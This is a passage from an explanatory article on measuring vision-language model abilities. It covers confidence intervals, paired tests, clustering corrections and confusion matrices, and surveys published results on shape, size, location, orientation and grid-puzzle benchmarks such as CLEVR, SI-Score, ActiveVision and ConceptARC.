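| Accuracy (%) | Straight (0, 90, 180, 270 degrees) | Diagonal | All orientations |
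|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 46 | 73 |
| Medium | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Large | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All sizes | 100 | 82 | 91 |

The scores for small shapes and for diagonals are both much higher than 46%, because each averages low-scoring images with high-scoring ones. The score is 91% for every shape and every location, so neither of those breakdowns reveals the fault.

Varying one factor at a time from a medium upright shape would also reveal no errors. None of the 210 images in that design shows a small diagonal shape, so the model would score 100%.

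In this example, the single-factor scores are enough to locate the fault. The model makes no mistakes on medium, large or straight shapes, so every mistake must involve a small diagonal one. Real models usually make some mistakes everywhere, and then very different faults can produce the same single-factor scores, as with these two invented models:

| Accuracy (%) | Small, straight | Small, diagonal | Larger, straight | Larger, diagonal |
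|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 48 | 90 | 90 |
| Model B | 76 | 62 | 97 | 83 |

Models A and B both score 69% on small shapes, 90% on larger ones, 90% on straight orientations and 76% on diagonals. Model A has trouble only with small diagonal shapes, while Model B loses 14 points on diagonals at any size and 21 points on small shapes at any orientation. Only a table that splits the scores by both size and orientation shows this difference.

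### How precise each score is

If a model gets five of the ten images in a cell right, its true accuracy on images of that kind could be well above or below 50%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that accuracy. If the researcher repeated the test many times with new images and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

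The usual formula for n images and an observed accuracy of p is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly for small groups. Two right out of ten gives a range from −5% to 45%, and ten out of ten gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

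(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Group | Right | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| One cell | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Small shapes at one diagonal orientation | 166 of 360 | 41% to 51% |
| All small diagonal shapes | 662 of 1,440 | 43% to 49% |

A single cell can therefore reveal only a large fault. Even a model that scores ten out of ten on a cell, which some grid-puzzle suites require for a pass, could have a true accuracy of 75% there. Pooling the 144 cells gives a precise average, but this average describes each cell well only if the cells are alike.

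Comparing individual cells can turn up differences that are due to chance. If the true accuracy in every small diagonal cell were 46%, the model would still get eight or more images right in about five of the 144 cells, and at most one right in about three others. A researcher who picked out those cells might wrongly report that the model recognises small Ls at bottom left but not small hearts at top right.

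Statisticians correct for this when they make many comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers often accept a result if its p-value is below 5%, but 864 such tests would produce about 43 false alarms even if no cell were unusual. Holm's correction makes the threshold stricter. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/m, the next smallest below 5%/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

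*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied this correction to published scores for nine language models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. Comparing every pair takes 36 tests. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have passed the 5% threshold if tested alone.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it can miss real faults when there are hundreds of cells. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It suits a first search through a synthetic suite because the researcher can then retest only the flagged cells, using a few hundred newly generated images for each.

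### Matched pairs

It is easier to compare two conditions if each image in one has a partner in the other. A generator can draw the same record twice, changing the orientation from 0 to 45 degrees and keeping the colour, position and order of the options. Suppose 100 such pairs give these results:

| | Diagonal version right | Diagonal version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Upright version right | 78 | 12 |
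| Upright version wrong | 2 | 8 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. McNemar's test uses only the 14 of the 100 pairs in which the two versions had different results. If orientation made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 12 to 2 would happen about 1.3% of the time. Treating the images as two separate groups of 100 would give a p-value of about 4.6%, which is weaker evidence.

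Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain from pairing the scores of two models that answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes this shared difficulty. In one of his examples, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

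*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) uses paired scenes and a crossed design to test whether models can tell which of two overlapping shapes is in front. The front shape is either larger or smaller than the other, and either higher or lower in the image. Each of the four combinations has 100 scenes, and each scene has a twin in which the two shapes swap identities. Neither size nor vertical position predicts the answer, so a model has to use the overlap.

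### Why images from one template are not independent

The formulas for confidence intervals assume that each image provides separate evidence, but the ten images in a cell share a shape, size, orientation and grid square. If a model mistakes a small T at 45 degrees for an arrow, it will probably do so in all ten colours, so the ten images provide little more evidence than one.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The suite contains every small diagonal cell in equal numbers, so the interval of 43% to 49% is wide enough for a claim about those cells. For a claim about similar conditions outside the suite, the researcher has to treat each cell as a group:

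effective number of images = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of images in a group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 1,440 images are equivalent to about 262 independent images, and the interval widens to between 40% and 52%. For a claim about shapes in general, the groups are the four shapes, which are too few for any formula to give a reliable interval.

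The correction can be large. DROP is a reading test with several questions about each passage. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

A common solution is to resample whole groups. The researcher draws groups at random, allowing repeats, and computes the accuracy, then repeats this thousands of times to see how much the accuracy varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. It cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. But resampling is unreliable with few groups. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues got correct intervals for small datasets only from a Bayesian model that included the groups.

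### Measuring an interaction

Logistic regression estimates how each factor changes the odds of a right answer, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9. With two factors, the model is

log(odds) = b₀ + b₁ × small + b₂ × diagonal + b₃ × small × diagonal,

where "small" and "diagonal" are 1 if the description applies and 0 if not. The interaction term, b₃, measures how much the effect of a diagonal changes when the shape is also small.

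For Model A above, b₁ and b₂ are zero because neither factor alone affects accuracy. For small diagonal shapes, the odds fall from 9 to 0.92 (48% right, 52% wrong), so b₃ is log(0.92/9), or about −2.3. A confidence interval for b₃ that excludes zero is evidence of an interaction.

A diagonal lowers Model B's accuracy by 14 points at either size, so the two factors don't interact when measured in percentage points. But the odds of a correct answer fall from 32 to 4.9 for larger shapes and only from 3.2 to 1.6 for small ones, which makes b₃ about +1.2. Whether two factors interact can therefore depend on the scale, so researchers should report the accuracies alongside the coefficients.

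With two factors, the table of accuracies is usually enough. Regression is more useful when there are many factors or when one varies continuously. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) uses it to separate the effect of object size from that of a measure of the model's internal representation. For the model LLaVA, an increase of one standard deviation in object size multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5 on questions about the scene and by about 0.7 on questions about the object.

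Ordinary logistic regression fails on the original example, where three of the four groups have no wrong answers. Their odds of a correct answer are infinite, so the software returns huge coefficients with meaningless error bars. Logistic regression also treats images as independent. NIST recommends the generalized linear mixed model, an extension that adds a separate difficulty term for each question or group of items.

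### CLEVR's results by question type

The best-known early breakdown of this kind comes from CLEVR. Johnson and colleagues sorted its questions by the final step needed to answer them, such as counting or comparing. On questions that compared attributes, such as "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", every model scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the best model could usually name the attributes of a single object.

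*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reran several of these models and reported exact figures. The table also includes a version of the best model with a different answer layer. This layer is the last part of the network and turns the combined information about the image and question into an answer.

| Question type | Most common answer (%) | Best 2016 model (%) | Same model, new answer layer (%) | People (%) |
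|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an attribute | 13–51 | 83–90 | 73–85 | 94–97 |
| Compare an attribute | 50–53 | 50–56 | 70–72 | 94–98 |
| Count objects | 35 | 58 | 60 | 87 |
| Say whether an object exists | 50 | 68 | 78 | 97 |
| All questions | 42 | 70 | 73 | 93 |

The model fails completely at comparing, which can't be seen from its overall score of 70%. Johnson and colleagues suggested that it could not attend to two objects at once and keep both in memory. Two other breakdowns of the scores fitted this explanation. On questions about an attribute of one object, the best model scored 93% when the question identified the object by its position relative to another, and 78% when it used a shared attribute, such as "the same colour as the cube". It also scored 92% on questions that formed a single chain of steps and 74% on those that joined two branches with "and".

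That explanation is less convincing given that the new answer layer raised accuracy on comparisons by 16 to 20 points without changing how the model attended to the image. Some information about both objects must already have been reaching the last layer. The breakdown correctly identified the weakness but could not show which part of the network caused it.

Comparing attributes is no longer the hard part of CLEVR. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) reports that InternVL2.5, a general vision-language model, scored 98.6% on attribute comparison and 90.3% overall. It scored lowest on counting questions, at 74.6%. The best systems trained on CLEVR score above 99% overall.

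### Effective question size

How useful a breakdown is depends on the property used to sort the items. Johnson and colleagues expected longer questions to be harder because they require more steps. They measured a question's size by the number of functions in its program, but accuracy on questions about attributes seemed unrelated to size.

This was because models could often skip steps and still be right. In one image, a grey cylinder has a large brown cube behind it and a small brown cube in front. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The researchers removed steps from the question's program one at a time, starting with the first to run, and checked whether the answer changed.

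| Version of the program | Objects whose colour it looks up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cylinder, collect what is behind it, keep the cubes | Large cube | Brown |
| Collect what is behind any object, keep the cubes | Large cube | Brown |
| Keep the cubes | Both cubes | Brown |
| Keep everything | Both cubes and the cylinder | Brown and grey |

The third version is the shortest that still gives only the right answer, so the effective question is "What color is the cube?" The original program has seven functions and the effective one has four.

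When the researchers sorted the questions by effective size, every model made more mistakes as the size increased. Sorting by full length had mixed questions that needed many steps with questions that only appeared to need them.

One weakness of effective size as a factor is that the generator does not set it directly. It depends on the scene, because a model can skip fewer steps when the scene has many different objects. Questions with a larger effective size may therefore also come with more complicated images. A researcher could separate the two by comparing questions of different effective sizes about the same image.

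### SI-Score

SI-Score breaks down accuracy on realistic images by object size, location and rotation. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 backgrounds, making 611,608 images in three sets:

| Factor | Levels | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1% to 100% of the image, in steps of 1% | Upright, centred |
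| Location | 441 points on a grid | Upright, 20% of the image |
| Rotation | 18 angles, each at four sizes | Centred |

The researchers compared two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and a larger one, after training on different amounts of data. With more data, accuracy became more even across all three factors, especially for the larger network. Accuracy improved more for objects near the edges of the image than for those in the middle. Among sizes, it improved most for objects covering 10% to 20% of the image.

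*SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders et al., 2021) used the images to compare types of network. Two versions of ResNet-50 differed only in how they rescale the numbers inside the network. The version with GroupNorm did better on small objects, and the one with BatchNorm did better on objects covering at least 40% of the image. The GroupNorm version's accuracy also varied less with the object's location and slightly less with its rotation. Vision transformers did relatively better on objects near the edges of the image than convolutional networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. The two types differed little in how they responded to size and rotation.

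To measure how stable a model was across locations, the researchers divided its accuracy at each location by its best accuracy anywhere. This relative accuracy makes models of different strength comparable, but the more stable model can still be less accurate at every location. A model that scores 40% in the middle and 36% at the edge has a relative accuracy of 90% at the edge, while one that scores 80% and 64% has a relative accuracy of only 80% there. So the finding that CLIP was more stable across locations than a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy was over ten points higher doesn't show that CLIP was more accurate at any location.

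Because objects centred near an edge are partly cut off, SI-Score's edge results also mix the effects of location and missing parts. Djolonga and colleagues report similar results after removing images with less than 75% of the object visible, so missing parts probably do not explain the whole pattern. Rotation and size are the only attributes SI-Score varies together, so it could not show that a model fails on rotated objects near the edge.

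### What the wrong answers show

Because accuracy counts all wrong answers alike, different faults can produce the same score. A confusion matrix can separate these faults by counting how often the model gave each answer to each kind of item.

In the worked example, suppose the model recognises 28% of small diagonal shapes. If it chooses at random among the four options for the rest, it gets another 18% right and scores 46%. If it always answers "arrow" for the rest, it also scores 46%:

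| Correct shape | Accuracy with random guesses (%) | Accuracy when "arrow" is the default (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T | 46 | 28 |
| L | 46 | 28 |
| Heart | 46 | 28 |
| Arrow | 46 | 100 |
| Average | 46 | 46 |

The model scores perfectly on arrows because "arrow" is its default answer. It gives that answer for about 1,138 of the 1,440 images, but only 360 of those show arrows, so the answer is right 32% of the time. A researcher should therefore check both how often the model recognises arrows and how often its "arrow" answers are right.

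Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, found defaults like this in four commercial chat models. They used eye charts made of Es of different sizes that point right, left, up or down. On each of four charts, all 61 Es pointed the same way. In its fast mode, Gemini read nearly all of the Es correctly when they pointed right, as a normal E does, but only 11% when they pointed left, 1.4% when they pointed down and none when they pointed up. "Right" accounted for 59% of its wrong answers, so its high score on the right-pointing chart is weak evidence that it could read the direction.

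Claude had a more specific problem in fast mode. It read every E pointing down and almost every E pointing left correctly, but none pointing up, and 80% of its wrong answers were "down". It seems to have recognised that the letter was vertical but mistaken up for its mirror image, down. It also got 98.7% right on charts with mixed directions, so if those included Es pointing up, it could sometimes tell the two apart.

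The models usually gave every E on a uniform chart the same answer, so the letters were not independent. Wasif and colleagues count each letter separately when they report Gemini's overall accuracy in fast mode as 43.0%, with an interval from 41.9% to 44.1%. The number of errors implies about 135 charts, and counting each chart once would widen the interval to roughly 35% to 51%. Even that wider interval treats repeated runs on the same six charts as independent. The added uncertainty is still far too small to explain the difference between 0% and 100% accuracy on particular directions.

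Wrong answers can also show whether an apparent improvement is real. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell how far a photograph has been rotated. The models nearly always recognised upright photographs, but confused 90 degrees with 270. Prompting one Gemini Flash model to reason step by step raised its accuracy at 90 degrees from 30% to 63%, but lowered its accuracy at 270 from 44% to 19%. The average of the two rose only from 37% to 41%. Most of the change came from the model answering "90" more often, not from telling the two rotations apart. Training a model on the task had a similar effect, with gains at one angle matched by losses at the other.

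When the answers are numbers, the researcher can average the signed errors to see whether a model tends to count too high, as GPT-4.1 did with chess pieces, or too low, as it did with poker cards. Errors that cancel out suggest that the counting is unreliable but has no consistent bias.

Running each image several times shows whether a model fails on the same images each time. A model that scores 46% may get the same 46% of images right in every run, or get each image right in about 46% of runs. NIST found such a difference between two sets of language questions on which models averaged about 83%. Compared with questions about whether an argument was valid, word problems about small tables produced results that varied more from question to question but less when a model answered the same question again. If a model always fails on the same images, the researcher can look for what those images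 have in common, but the images alone cannot explain failures that change from run to run.

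## What current vision-language models get right and wrong

Recent vision-language models can usually name a familiar object, but they often fail to compare, locate, count or trace shapes exactly. Researchers have tested models from 2024 to mid-2026 on these skills, one attribute at a time. Companies have since replaced most of those models, so each result needs a model name and a date.

### Shape

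Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models recognise a shape when its orientation and texture change. To make shapes that have no names, they wrote a program that turns a photograph black and white at a random threshold and cuts out one connected patch. The model has to pick which of panels B, C and D contains the shape in panel A. Random guessing would score 33%, and people scored 100% even when both orientation and texture changed.

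The table gives results for four models on this dataset, LAS&T. Plain shapes are white on black. In the textured images, the shape and the background both have random textures.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain | Plain, rotated | Textured | Textured, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 97 | 89 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 97 | 82 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97 | 90 | 73 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 98 | 78 | 58 |

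Rotation lowers GPT-4o's score by two percentage points on plain shapes and ten on textured ones, but drops in points are hard to compare when scores are this close to 100%. Measured by the odds of a correct answer, rotation hurts GPT-4o slightly more on the plain shapes. Testing harder plain shapes would show more clearly whether texture makes rotation more of a problem.

Some of the loss may also come from difficulty finding the shape. GPT-4o scored 95% when the shape had a texture and the background was black, but 89% when the background had a texture too.

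The models matched outlines of familiar objects better than nameless shapes. When rotation and texture both changed, GPT-4o matched 91% of the familiar outlines and 79% of the nameless shapes, while Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 77% and 58%. Eppel and colleagues note that the nameless shapes should be easier to tell apart because they have more distinctive details.

They suspected that the models were relying on something like a verbal description. To test this, they had a model describe each shape in words and a second model choose using only the descriptions. GPT-4o scored 77% this way, almost the same as with the images. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68%, ten points higher than with the images. These scores fit the suspicion but don't prove it, since a model could reach a similar score by comparing the images in some other way.

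### Size

Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave 51 vision tests, of the kind a neurologist might use with a stroke patient, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran the tests between August and November 2024 and reported the results in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

In the line-length test, the model receives two images, each with one horizontal line in the centre, and has to judge whether the lines are equally long. The test uses 30 pairs of lines, and a separate size test uses 30 pairs of circles. In a test with unfamiliar shapes, the model sees a solid white blob and two blobs filled with printed characters, and has to pick the character-filled blob whose outline matches the white one's.

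Clinicians usually consider a patient impaired on a test if their score is more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude scored in the impaired range on 18 of 50 tests, and Gemini on 16. The models matched or beat people at naming ordinary drawings and silhouettes but did significantly worse at judging simple features such as length and size. Storrs calls this pattern "incredibly rare" in a human (University of Auckland, *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*).

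Most of the object tests asked the model to name something, while the tests of simple features asked it to compare or match images. The models may therefore be bad at comparing images in general, rather than at perceiving simple features. Tangtartharakul and Storrs acknowledge this confound. A crossed design that also asked "same or different?" about familiar objects would separate the two explanations.

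A few of the tests also have no factually correct answer. In one, a square partly covers a circle, or a circle partly covers a square. The model gets full marks for judging the partly covered shape more similar to the complete shape than to one with a piece cut out, because people usually judge it that way. A model that compares only the visible parts would score badly without having made a mistake.

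*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) measures how large a size difference has to be before a model notices it. The generated images in its benchmark, SalBench, each show a seven-by-seven grid of objects, one of which differs from the rest in colour, orientation or size, and the model has to name the property that differs. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

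| Property that differs | Large difference (%) | Medium (%) | Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 96.2 | 96.2 | 98.6 |
| Colour | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.1 |
| Size | 93.3 | 59.1 | 36.8 |

A small size difference means that the odd object has between 0.5 and 1.5 times the area of the others. GPT-4o did little better than the 33% or so expected from guessing among three properties. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model, showed a similar pattern, falling from 94.2% to 46.0% on size while staying above 95% on orientation.

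GPT-4o's orientation score doesn't fall even when the odd object is turned by less than 30 degrees. Either the model is very sensitive to orientation or it tends to answer "orientation" when its confidence is low. The second explanation would also account for some of its low scores on size. A confusion matrix would show which is right.

Drawing a red box around the odd object lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on large size differences from 93.3% to 42.5%, possibly because the box made the object differ in colour.

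The paper's best-known figure, 47.6% for GPT-4o, comes from photographs, where the model chooses among seven properties and several can apply at once. On the generated images it scored 89.2%. Both numbers are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

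### Location

Models can often find roughly where something is but still miss small gaps. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) asked four models whether two equal circles overlapped or touched, and varied the gap between them. The table gives the accuracy of three of these models when the circles overlapped by 5% of their diameter and when a gap of the same size separated them.

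| Model | Slight overlap (%) | Small gap (%) | All distances (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 18 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 70 | 93.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 82 | 90.8 |

GPT-4o usually answered "yes" when the circles were close, so its 97% accuracy on slight overlaps is weak evidence that it could detect them. Claude tended to answer "no" when the circles were close.

In February 2026, Levental set a harder test of location in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking were told to copy out fifteen 15-by-15 grids without using code. One set of images showed filled cells as hash signs and empty cells as full stops, while the other showed the cells as black and white squares.

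On average, about 60 of the 225 cells in a grid were filled. The last two rows of the table show the scores for always giving the same answer, calculated from this average.

| Answer from | F1, text symbols (%) | F1, squares (%) | Cells right, squares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 | 73.3 |
| Every cell empty | 0 | 0 | about 73 |
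| Every cell filled | about 42 | about 42 | about 27 |

On the squares, Gemini got about as many cells right as a blank grid would, and the other two models got fewer. None reached the F1 score of a completely filled grid.

Gemini's average combines two very different results, because it could locate separate squares fairly well until there were too many of them. On the five sparsest grids, its F1 score on the squares averaged 68.0%, compared with 44.3% for ChatGPT and 30.2% for Claude. On the other ten grids, it scored 5% to 20% and often produced the same L-shaped pattern whatever the image showed.

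Neighbouring black squares merge into larger areas, while hash signs stay separate. Levental tested whether this merging explained the gap by adding gridlines for Claude, but its F1 score rose only from 29.6% to 32.6%. The scoring may explain some of the gap, because a square copied one cell too far to the right counts as completely wrong. ChatGPT sometimes wrote rows of 16 or 17 characters, which would shift the cells after the mistake. A score based on distance would distinguish small shifts like these from random placement.

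Levental ran each condition once, except for a second Gemini run that did worse. These runs are enough to show a gap of 34 to 54 points in F1 between text and squares, but not to rank the models on squares. The test also asked for exact positions in a crowded grid, so a model that fails it may still be able to tell which corner of an image a shape is in.

### Orientation

GPT-4o's high orientation score on SalBench shows at most that it can detect when one object is turned differently from the rest. Naming the direction and predicting what a shape will look like after a rotation are separate tasks. The commercial models that Wasif and colleagues tested on eye charts often named the wrong direction.

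*Do Vision-Language Models Rotate in Mind?*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tests mental rotation with a benchmark called TransformEval. The model sees an L, T, F, Z or arrow on a grid, reads an instruction such as "rotate 315° clockwise, then move 3 squares right", and picks the result from four images. People scored 95.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.2% and GPT-4o 28.7%.

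Each wrong option contains one particular mistake, so the choices show where the models went wrong:

| Option chosen | Guessing (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 28.7 | 47.2 |
| Shape not moved | 25 | 34.3 | 24.7 |
| Moved the wrong way | 25 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Wrong angle | 25 | 15.3 | 6.7 |

Gemini chose an image with the wrong angle only 6.7% of the time, so most of its errors on this rotation test involved movement. This doesn't show that it can work out how a shape looks after rotation, because three of the four options have the correct angle, and a model can avoid the wrong one by rejecting the image that looks different from the others. RAVEN's answer options had a similar flaw. A cleaner test would leave out the movement and give every option a different angle.

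The three-dimensional version uses chains of 10 to 20 cubes, rotated twice. Gemini scored 29.8% and GPT-4o 24.7%, both close to chance, while people scored 89.4%. Gemini's mistakes were also spread across the wrong options about as they would be if it were guessing.

The models did better on the reverse task, where they saw the shape before and after and had to identify the change. Gemini scored 71.3% on flat shapes and 54.9% on the cubes. The paper concludes that the models match patterns rather than simulate the movement. But the two tasks also differ in how many images the model has to compare, which could explain part of the gap.

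### ActiveVision

ActiveVision, a suite of 17 tasks from July 2026, includes the scattered dots and photograph-like ropes that Zhang and colleagues generated. Their program also draws new outlines and winding paths for every item, and an image model makes the drawings look like photographs.

The tasks fall into three groups: scanning, such as counting the separate fields in an aerial view; tracing, such as listing the labels along a tangled rope; and comparison, such as counting the patches of cloth that match a template. Zhang and colleagues tested six models at their highest reasoning settings, without code. Answers had to be exactly right, so a model that counted nine loops instead of ten got no credit.

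| Task group | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning (5 tasks) | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 13 of 150 |
| Tracing (5 tasks) | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 5 of 150 |
| Comparison (7 tasks) | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 12 of 210 |
| All tasks | 9 of 85 (10.6%) | 3 of 85 (3.5%) | 30 of 510 (5.9%) |

Three people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per item, which shows that the image model had not made the items unsolvable. The vision-language models saw only the photograph-like versions, so the results do not show how much of the difficulty came from the realistic textures. Testing the same models on the original drawings would measure this.

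More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score only a little, from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at its highest setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per item. With no reasoning, the image made no measurable difference, since the model scored 2.4% without it too.

The wrong answers follow a different pattern in each group.

**Counting.** All the models undercounted, and they missed a larger share of the objects as the number increased.

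**Tracing.** Three tasks require the model to trace a path and list its six or more steps in order. Across 18 runs covering different models and reasoning settings, no model completed a single path, and most went wrong in the first or second step. By comparison, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete about half of the six-step paths.

**Comparison.** In two of the tasks, the model lists the places where two panels differ. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 found 27% of the real differences but also reported differences in 21% of the identical pairs, so it could hardly tell differing pairs from identical ones. Reasoning at medium effort and above made "same" its default answer, and it missed every difference and raised no false alarms. Claude Fable 5 at its highest setting found 12% of the differences, with false alarms in 8% of identical pairs.

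### Letting the models write code

Zhang and colleagues also tested three coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs to analyse an image. Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, GPT-5.5 solved 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24.7%.

Code helped most with comparison tasks, where a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits. The agents scored between 43% and 66% on these tasks. On tracing tasks, Fable 5 solved 10 of 25 items, Opus 4.8 solved 3, and GPT-5.5 solved 1. No agent solved any item that asked for the number of tangled loops.

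One failure shows why the programs were not enough. The task was to count the enclosed areas in a network, which one can calculate from its junctions and connections:

enclosed areas = connections − junctions + 1

The network had 77 connections and 68 junctions, so the answer was 10. Because of the cobblestones in the picture, the agent's program found only 67 connections and 56 junctions, which gives 12. The agent drew the detected points on the image but did not notice that many were missing.

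Fable 5 took about 14 minutes and $7.63 per item with code. It scored 50.6% when working with its tools and 3.5% by looking alone, so a report of either figure should specify the setting.

### What five items per task can show

ActiveVision has only five items per task. If a model gets none of them right, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from 0% to 43%. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 tasks, but it might solve a third of new items on some of them. With 100 items per task, a score of zero would lower the upper limit to 3.7%.

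The overall scores are more precise. GPT-5.5's interval is 6% to 19%, and the lowest-scoring person got 94.1%. That gap is far too large to be chance, and so is Fable 5's rise from 3 correct answers without code to 43 with it.

The difference between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 is less certain. The only task on which both got anything right was counting the shapes that appear exactly once, where each solved one item. If they solved the same item, GPT-5.5 alone solved eight items and Fable 5 alone solved two, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 11%. If they solved different items, the counts are nine and three, and the p-value is about 15%. In either case, these 85 items aren't enough to conclude that GPT-5.5 is better.

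### How quickly the results go out of date

The circle test above is one of seven tasks in BlindTest, which also includes counting line intersections and nested squares. The four models that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested in 2024 averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing. The newest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored well above that average at 77.8%, while its predecessor, Claude 3 Sonnet, scored 45.7%. Accuracy on counting overlapping pentagons rose from 1.9% to 77.7% between the two versions.

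*BabyVision* shows a similar change within 2026. In January, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) published 388 visual puzzles of 22 types, based partly on textbooks and tests for children. They collected the images from the web and wrote the questions by hand. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. Gemini's scores varied by type, and it was not the best model on every type. It got 66.7% on counting clusters but only 13.2% on following lines, where GPT-5.2 got 31.6%.

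Later that year, the Chinese developer Qwen reported 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, had scored 28.9%, so the improvement didn't come from making the model larger. With "CI", presumably a code interpreter, Qwen3.8-27B scored 85.6%.

Some of the improvement could come from training on similar puzzles. Researchers can't simply generate another 388 BabyVision items to find out, because people chose and checked each one. They could rerun ActiveVision's programs, check the redrawn images, and test whether newer models still lose a path within two steps or answer "same" by default.

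## Testing abstract concepts with families of grid puzzles

Concepts such as "inside", "same" and "order" apply to almost any objects, so a few kinds of image cannot cover them. Researchers test these concepts with families of grid puzzles. Each puzzle in a family uses the same concept in a different rule, and the solver must work out that rule from a few examples.

The format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of 1,000 puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. In each one, the solver sees a few pairs of grids and has to apply the rule that links them to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Language models usually receive them as digits that stand for colours, as in this one-row puzzle, modelled on a real one:

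```
Example 1    3 3 5 3 3   →   5
Example 2    2 6 8       →   6
Example 3    1 1 4 7 7   →   4
Test         9 2 5       →   ?
```

The intended rule is to keep only the middle cell, so the answer is 2.

Many ARC puzzles need more than one idea. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes one in which grey lines divide the grid into regions, each with a single coloured cell at its centre. The solver has to fill each region with a colour that depends on that cell: pink if the cell is blue, orange if it is red, cyan if it is green and purple if it is yellow. A solver that fails may have missed the regions, the centres or the colour code. A total ARC score adds up hundreds of results like this, so it doesn't show which concepts a solver has.

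### Ten puzzles for each concept

Success on one puzzle is hard to interpret too, because the solver may have found the answer without using the intended concept. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) addressed both problems by choosing 16 concepts and writing ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle. They kept the puzzles simple, since many of Chollet's are hard even for people.

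The puzzles for one concept differ widely. In one "Same and Different" puzzle, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that point the same way. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they are not. A shortcut might solve one of these puzzles but is unlikely to solve all ten for the concept.

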